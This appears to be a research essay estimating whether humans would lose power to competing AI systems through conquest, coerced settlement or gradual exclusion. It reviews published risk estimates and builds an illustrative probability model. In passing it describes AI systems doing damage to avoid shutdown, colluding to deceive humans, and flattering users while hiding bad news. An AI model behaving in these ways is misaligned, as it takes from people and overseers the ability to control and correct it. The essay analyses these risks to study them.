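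The inquiry had limits. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents they selected to study had used the board, but the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched may include many that never found it, so the figures don't show how likely a typical agent would be to join.

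To learn how rival AI agents treat one another, researchers could run a contained experiment with agents from competing developers and let only one team pass. Each team would then have a reason to mislead the others, and researchers could see whether agents still shared information across teams and kept their promises. They could also add a human team with something valuable to offer, to see whether the agents made a deal with the humans or settled everything among themselves.

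### People who hand over decisions

Exclusion would be easier if people gave up decisions willingly. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examines this in 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It treats a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each problem, from none to severe.

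| Problem | What counts as severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs that the problem occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

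The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential. It probably understates the problem, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to tell the chatbot. Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% of them would be 76,000.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one problem, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent its words with few or no changes. Some people who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it and felt that the words weren't theirs.

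People often seem to like this. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than usual. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different kinds of people may have started giving feedback.

The severe rates depend on how accurately another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If 1% of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in twenty of those as severe, that error alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05%, which is most of the highest figure in the table.

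People may also defer to a chatbot for less worrying reasons. They follow a doctor's advice because it is usually good, and much of Claude's advice may be good too. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis, and such people might lean heavily on whoever was available. A single conversation doesn't show whether the user also asked a friend.

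*Who's in Charge?* links these patterns to gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI assistants. Such teams could outcompete people working alone by being faster or more capable, even if their work didn't reflect their human members' values. The economy and culture could then drift away from what people want, although a person had approved each piece of work.

That is plausible, but the study mostly measures a different kind of delegation. It would normally classify an engineer who lets Claude write all her code as not disempowered at all, even if soon nobody at her company could write it without AI. Software made up about 40% of the conversations and had some of the lowest rates. So the low rates are only mildly reassuring about exclusion, and like the labour-market data, they don't measure leverage.

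A more informative study would follow the same people and organisations for a year or more. Researchers could randomly give some users an assistant that asks what they think before it gives advice, then compare how well the two groups decide without help. In a hospital or a tax office, they could, with safeguards in place, add deliberate mistakes to the AI's recommendations and count how often staff overruled them. They could also switch the system off for a week to see whether staff could still do the work.

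## Which route is more likely

Suppose a balance among AI powers lasts, and the humans living under it lose most of their resources or influence. This could happen through conquest, coerced settlement or exclusion. The probabilities of these three routes add up to 100% because they are conditional on humans losing out. Humans might avoid all three if enough AI powers care about people or if humans keep some leverage.

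An estimate of the chance of conquest is easy to misread if it leaves out the condition that humans lose their position. If humans have a 60% chance of losing their position, and 20% of those cases involve conquest, the overall chance of conquest is 12%.

A case that involves both routes is classified here by the route through which humans first lose most of what they had. If AI firms buy most of the land and AI armies seize the rest fifty years later, the case counts as exclusion. Power concentration is outside the question because some humans are still in charge.

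### Published estimates

No published estimate seems to address exactly this question, but several could be mistaken for an answer. The oldest is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Assuming that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, respondents estimated how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause.

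Most later estimates are one person's guess. Critch gives his in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave his in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin. In his notes on industrial growth, Greenblatt also estimates how many people would die after a takeover, and a reader who disagreed published rival estimates in 2026. In February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk answered a question on the subject before a meeting.

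| Who | Date | Supposing that | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 researchers, in the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* | 2021 | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Each of five scenarios | Medians of 10–12.5% each, and 20% for anything else |
| Christiano, under *But why would the AI kill us?* | 2023 | AI systems take over | Billions of deaths | About 50% |
| Critch, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* | 2024 | Nothing | Human extinction by 2050 | 35% from losing control of an early AGI, plus 50% from gradually ceding control |
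| Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | 2025 | Nothing | All humans disempowered although alignment is solved | A tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment |
| Duvenaud, interviewed by Wilbin | 2025 | Nothing | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% |
| Greenblatt, of Redwood Research | 2025 | Misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power | Deaths | 50% of people on average, and a 25% chance of extinction |
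| A reader of Greenblatt's notes | 2026 | Nothing | Deaths caused by superintelligence | 29% for extinction or a tiny captive remnant, 8% for between 1% and 99% of people, 63% for under 1% |
| 59 people who work on existential risk | 2026 | Nothing | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### Why none of them answers the question

Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates both start from a takeover. Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AI systems gain by paying or trading with humans, as long as the AI systems mostly keep their side of the deals. His estimate would therefore exclude a case where AI firms bought up the world's farmland, no matter how many people went hungry.

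Redwood Research's notes are still useful because they sort deaths by cause. Given a takeover, they put the chance that industrial growth kills everyone at about 15%, that the takeover itself does at about 5%, and that AI systems kill everyone because they want to at about 4%. So more than half of the extinction risk comes from side effects, even after AI systems have seized power. This breakdown doesn't show how people would lose control.

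The 2026 reply looks much more pessimistic, estimating that about 89% of people would die in a takeover, against Greenblatt's 50%. But this figure seems to count only the 37% of cases with substantial deaths as takeovers. If 20 percentage points of the remaining 63% were also takeovers, but with hardly any deaths, the average would fall to about 58%, close to Greenblatt's.

Such estimates also vary widely with judgement. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant first gave a 50% chance that AI systems would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered it to about 20%. Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to spare humans at 85%, while a commenter on the notes puts it at no more than 10–15%.

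Davidson's ratio is more relevant because it concerns disempowerment rather than deaths. But it applies to worlds where people have solved alignment, and the AI powers in this question are not fully aligned. The other side of his ratio also combines power concentration with every kind of catastrophe that misaligned AI could cause, including some that would be exclusion. He finds gradual disempowerment more plausible when AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, though he is still not convinced. Duvenaud disagrees with him about the aligned case too, and thinks competition could push humans out even if every AI system did what its operator wanted.

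Critch's estimate comes closest to an answer. He assigns 35% to losing control of one of the first AGI systems and an additional 50% to a slow process, involving many parties, in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people. He expects 1–10% of humans to accept this process and grow more powerful during it, until AI systems replace them too. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of them, and perhaps as many as 10%, seem comfortable with AI causing human extinction. These conversations are weak evidence of what people would do if their own food supply were at risk.

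Critch's slow category makes up about 59% of his total risk (50 out of 85), but it includes deaths from armed conflict as well as from pollution and exhausted resources, and he doesn't say how much each contributes. If a third of the category ended in war, the share without war would be about 39% of the total. He also counts only extinction, so neither category includes outcomes in which humans live comfortably but have no say.

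The 2021 survey is mainly of historical interest. Two of its scenarios loosely resemble the routes here. In one, many AI systems seek influence and eventually take over. In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence. Respondents gave both scenarios about the same probability, but rated their confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

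The 2026 survey is more recent but combines extinction and disempowerment in one number. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. Someone who replied to the forum question *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up* similarly gave a single-digit probability for a sudden takeover that kills everyone and a higher one for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. In the interviews reported in *Big Picture AI Safety*, takeover by unaligned AI was the most common account of how a disaster might happen, while some experts stressed gradual disempowerment or the collapse of human institutions. Many people in each of these groups chose to work on AI risk because it worried them.

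### Whether people would resist

The reader who replied to Greenblatt thinks people are unlikely to let industry kill them without resisting. If they saw the oceans about to boil, they would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI systems in time or the AI systems would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die while the rest survived under AI rule, the AI systems would need to care enough to spare the survivors but too little to avoid the deaths, which the reader considers unlikely.

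He supports this by observing that defences often fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He also notes that most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The comparison with aircraft is weak because everyone on board is in the same crash, whereas famines and wars often kill an intermediate share of the population. About a million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people died in the famine of 1845–52, while merchants went on exporting the food they owned, sometimes under military guard. There were food riots and a small, unsuccessful rising in 1848, but most of the hungry were too weak, too scattered or too poorly armed to change the outcome. The famine is much closer to exclusion than a plane crash is, and resistance neither prevented it nor turned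 it into a war of extermination.

Resistance also has to start early. On the simple warming formula, only four doublings of energy use would raise waste-heat warming from less than 1°C to about 12°C. The AI powers would grow sixteen times as large over the same period. People who waited for plain evidence of danger would have about four years to organise if industry doubled every year, or about twenty if it doubled every five years.

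Davidson thinks slow change gives people a good chance to respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that a sudden takeover may become obvious only when it is too late, but a gradual loss of power lets people study the problem as it develops and use AI to help solve it. Everyone who stood to lose power would have a strong reason to join that effort. A commenter on Critch's post adds that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power today. The difficulty would then be getting them to agree that extinction was coming, and better AI forecasting tools might help.

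But Davidson also makes the most convincing case he can for the opposite outcome. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell AI systems that flatter their users and hide bad news from them. People come to believe that AI systems deserve to spend some resources on their own goals. Those who see what is happening disapprove of AI companies, so they start fewer of them and lose ground to those who don't see it. Resistance fails because too few people want to resist while they still can.

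He doubts that such a half-aligned world would last. Millions of AI systems might work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. If they were fairly well aligned, they would help make their successors better aligned, and humans would be safe. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work and seek power. This is a good reason to expect fewer half-aligned worlds, but a weaker reason to expect conquest in a balance of power, because AI systems that want power may still find fighting humans a waste of effort.

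Another commenter on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* gives a different reason to doubt that industry would be the cause of human extinction. Technology advanced enough to replace the whole human economy would probably also include weapons that could kill everyone quickly, and somebody might use them, or set them off by accident, long before pollution killed everyone. Critch agrees for any extinction that is complete within about ten years. He expects his slower process to finish between 2040 and 2050, which would require such weapons to remain unused for a long time.

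These arguments make fatal exclusion less likely than it first appears. They apply much less to exclusion that people can live with, because people are less likely to fight over a loss that leaves them comfortable. A family with food, a house and good medicine is unlikely to take up arms because two AI powers signed a treaty about the asteroid belt without consulting humans.

### Whether a clash comes before leverage runs out

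Humans and AI powers may eventually want incompatible things badly enough that neither will give way. They might disagree about who controls the chip factories, for example. The outcome would then depend on how much leverage humans still have.

| | Humans can do serious damage | Humans can do little damage |
|---|---|---|
| AI powers need human help | Both sides have reason to settle | AI powers may threaten people to make them work |
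| AI powers don't need human help | Fighting is most likely | Exclusion is most likely |

In the dangerous case, AI powers no longer need humans but still have reason to fear them. By attacking, they would remove a threat without losing useful workers. Humans would also have a reason to strike first because of the commitment problem, since they would be growing weaker every year.

If AI powers stopped needing people during a quiet period, and human weapons became obsolete before any serious dispute arose, there might never be a fight. By the time the AI powers wanted the land, its human owners would depend on their money and could not stop anyone who needed that money from selling.

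A government could keep nuclear missiles long after machines had taken over most work in the country, so the dangerous period would probably occur. Its length would depend on how fast AI output grew. Suppose humans can at first destroy 30% of what AI powers produce, and their weapons never improve. After five doublings of AI output, they can destroy less than 1% of it. That takes five years if output doubles yearly and 25 years if it doubles every five years.

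If a serious clash has a 10% chance of breaking out each year, the chance of at least one during this period is about 41% in the fast case and 93% in the slow one. Fast growth leaves fewer years in which a clash could happen, but it makes each clash more dangerous because humans lose strength faster and both sides have less time to negotiate. It would probably also raise the yearly chance of a clash, since AI powers would want more land and energy sooner. Overall, faster growth could make conquest either more or less likely.

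### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the probability of conquest depends on timing. Let e be the probability that a serious clash comes before humans lose their leverage, and v the probability that such a clash turns violent. Assume that a violent clash ends in conquest, since the question assumes humans lose. The probability of conquest is then e × v. If v is 0.5, this is 0.15 when e is 0.3 and 0.30 when e is 0.6.

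The rest has to go somewhere. Suppose that every early clash that stays peaceful ends in a coerced settlement. If there is no early clash, let humans lose by exclusion nine times out of ten. In the remaining case, AI powers threaten them anyway, perhaps to stop them from training new models. This gives:

conquest = e × v

coerced settlement = e × (1 − v) + 0.1 × (1 − e)

exclusion = 0.9 × (1 − e)

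| | Early clash has probability 0.3 | Early clash has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Coerced settlement | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Exclusion | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Every input here is invented. In the first column, exclusion is about four times as likely as conquest. In the second, the three routes are almost equally likely, and AI powers use or threaten force in 64% of cases.

The probability of exclusion depends most on the chance of an early clash (e). Raising e from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of exclusion by 27 percentage points. Changing the chance of violence (v) does not affect exclusion, but it shifts cases between conquest and coerced settlement, and that shift can be large. If e is 0.6, raising v from 0.25 to 0.75 raises the probability of conquest from 0.15 to 0.45.

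With v at 0.5, conquest is more likely than exclusion only if e is above about 0.64. Even if every early clash turned violent, e would have to be above about 0.47. Someone who thinks conquest is the main danger in a balance of power therefore has to believe that a clash is about as likely as not while humans are still strong, or that AI powers would often attack humans who were already weak.

The lower value of e may be right because a rising AI power usually does better by waiting, and patient AI powers could avoid every dispute until they were ready. But humans can also start a clash, and the more alert they are, the more likely they are to make demands or attack data centres while they still can. Alert people are also more likely to win lasting protection, and those cases drop out of the calculation. Better warning could therefore reduce the total chance that humans lose out while increasing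 the share of losses that come from conquest.

The tree leaves out wars that have little to do with human strength. An AI power might seize human power stations to gain an advantage over a rival, as Christiano fears, even if humans were harmless. A lasting balance makes such wars rarer but may not prevent small ones. If half of the "remaining" tenth of cases without an early clash ended this way, the probability of conquest would rise by 3.5 percentage points when e is 0.3 and by 2 points when e is 0.6.

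The inputs probably aren't independent either. If AI powers grow so fast that there is little time for an early clash, any clash that does occur is more likely to turn violent. With e at 0.3 and v at 0.8, the probability of conquest would be 0.24, not far below the 0.30 in the second column.

### How one route can lead to another

Exclusion could make a later conquest easy. Humans who had sold their factories, let machines run their armies and forgotten how to operate a power grid would struggle to defend what was left. An AI power might then attack for a gain too small to have justified a war earlier, such as a small plot of useful land. But it would also have less to gain, because humans would own little and threaten nobody. Some people warn about gradual disempowerment partly because they think it makes a takeover more likely.

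Even a 1% chance each year that AI powers would use force against excluded humans adds up to about a 63% chance over a century. Even if AI powers later attacked only a fifth of the human populations they had excluded, the share of cases with a conquest at some stage would be about 28% when e is 0.3 and 37% when it is 0.6, and much of the difference between the two columns would disappear.

Failed resistance could turn exclusion into open conflict more quickly. For example, rising land taxes could force farmers to sell, and their neighbours could occupy the fields to stop the new owners from building. If guards removed the occupiers and they then sabotaged a power line, the AI powers might respond by disarming the whole province. Each side might think the other started the conflict. Whether the loss counts as exclusion or conquest would depend on how much land the farmers had already sold.

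Exclusion without conflict can also follow coercion. The United States confined many Native American nations to reservations through wars and through treaties signed under threat. An 1887 law then divided much of the remaining land into private plots, and by 1934 the total held by Native Americans had fallen from about 138 million acres to about 48 million. The government took some of that land by declaring it surplus, but owners also lost land through sales and unpaid taxes. Humans who accepted a coerced settlement from AI powers might similarly lose the land it left them through ordinary transactions.

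*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, such as an overt AI takeover, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. This distinction is mostly about speed, so it doesn't separate routes that use force from those that don't. A conquest could take decades of small seizures, and a financial collapse could exclude most people within a month. But minor losses could plausibly accumulate until humans couldn't recover from a single decisive event.

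### Observations that would change the odds

Some developments would make exclusion a better bet:

- Companies run chip factories, mines and power stations for months without human staff, while relations between governments and AI systems remain calm. This would show that dependence was fading before a clash.
- Human incomes rise as their share of total income falls, and few people object.
- AI firms obtain land, energy and political influence through purchases and contracts, and courts rarely need to enforce them.

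Others would point towards conquest or coerced settlement:

- Governments begin to sabotage data centres, or AI systems do serious damage to avoid being shut down, while both sides still have a good chance of winning a fight.
- Industry starts to double within a year or less, so that a government which waits a few months to negotiate loses much of its strength.
- AI agents from competing developers make deals with one another in experiments and then cooperate in deceiving or attacking human participants.
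- Governments make concessions to AI systems after explicit threats, and more demands follow.

Humans would instead look more likely to keep their position if AI systems from different developers protected human property in tests, even when taking it would benefit all the systems and nobody would find out. The same would be true if voters won laws that preserve human control over essential infrastructure, and governments enforced those laws even after they became expensive.

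Whether essential industries can run without people is probably the most useful of these to measure soon. A government could ask the operators of power grids and chip factories to simulate a month without human staff and report which tasks stopped first. Repeating this every year would show how fast humans were losing that part of their leverage. Military planners would need a separate exercise to estimate how much damage humans could still do, and for how long.
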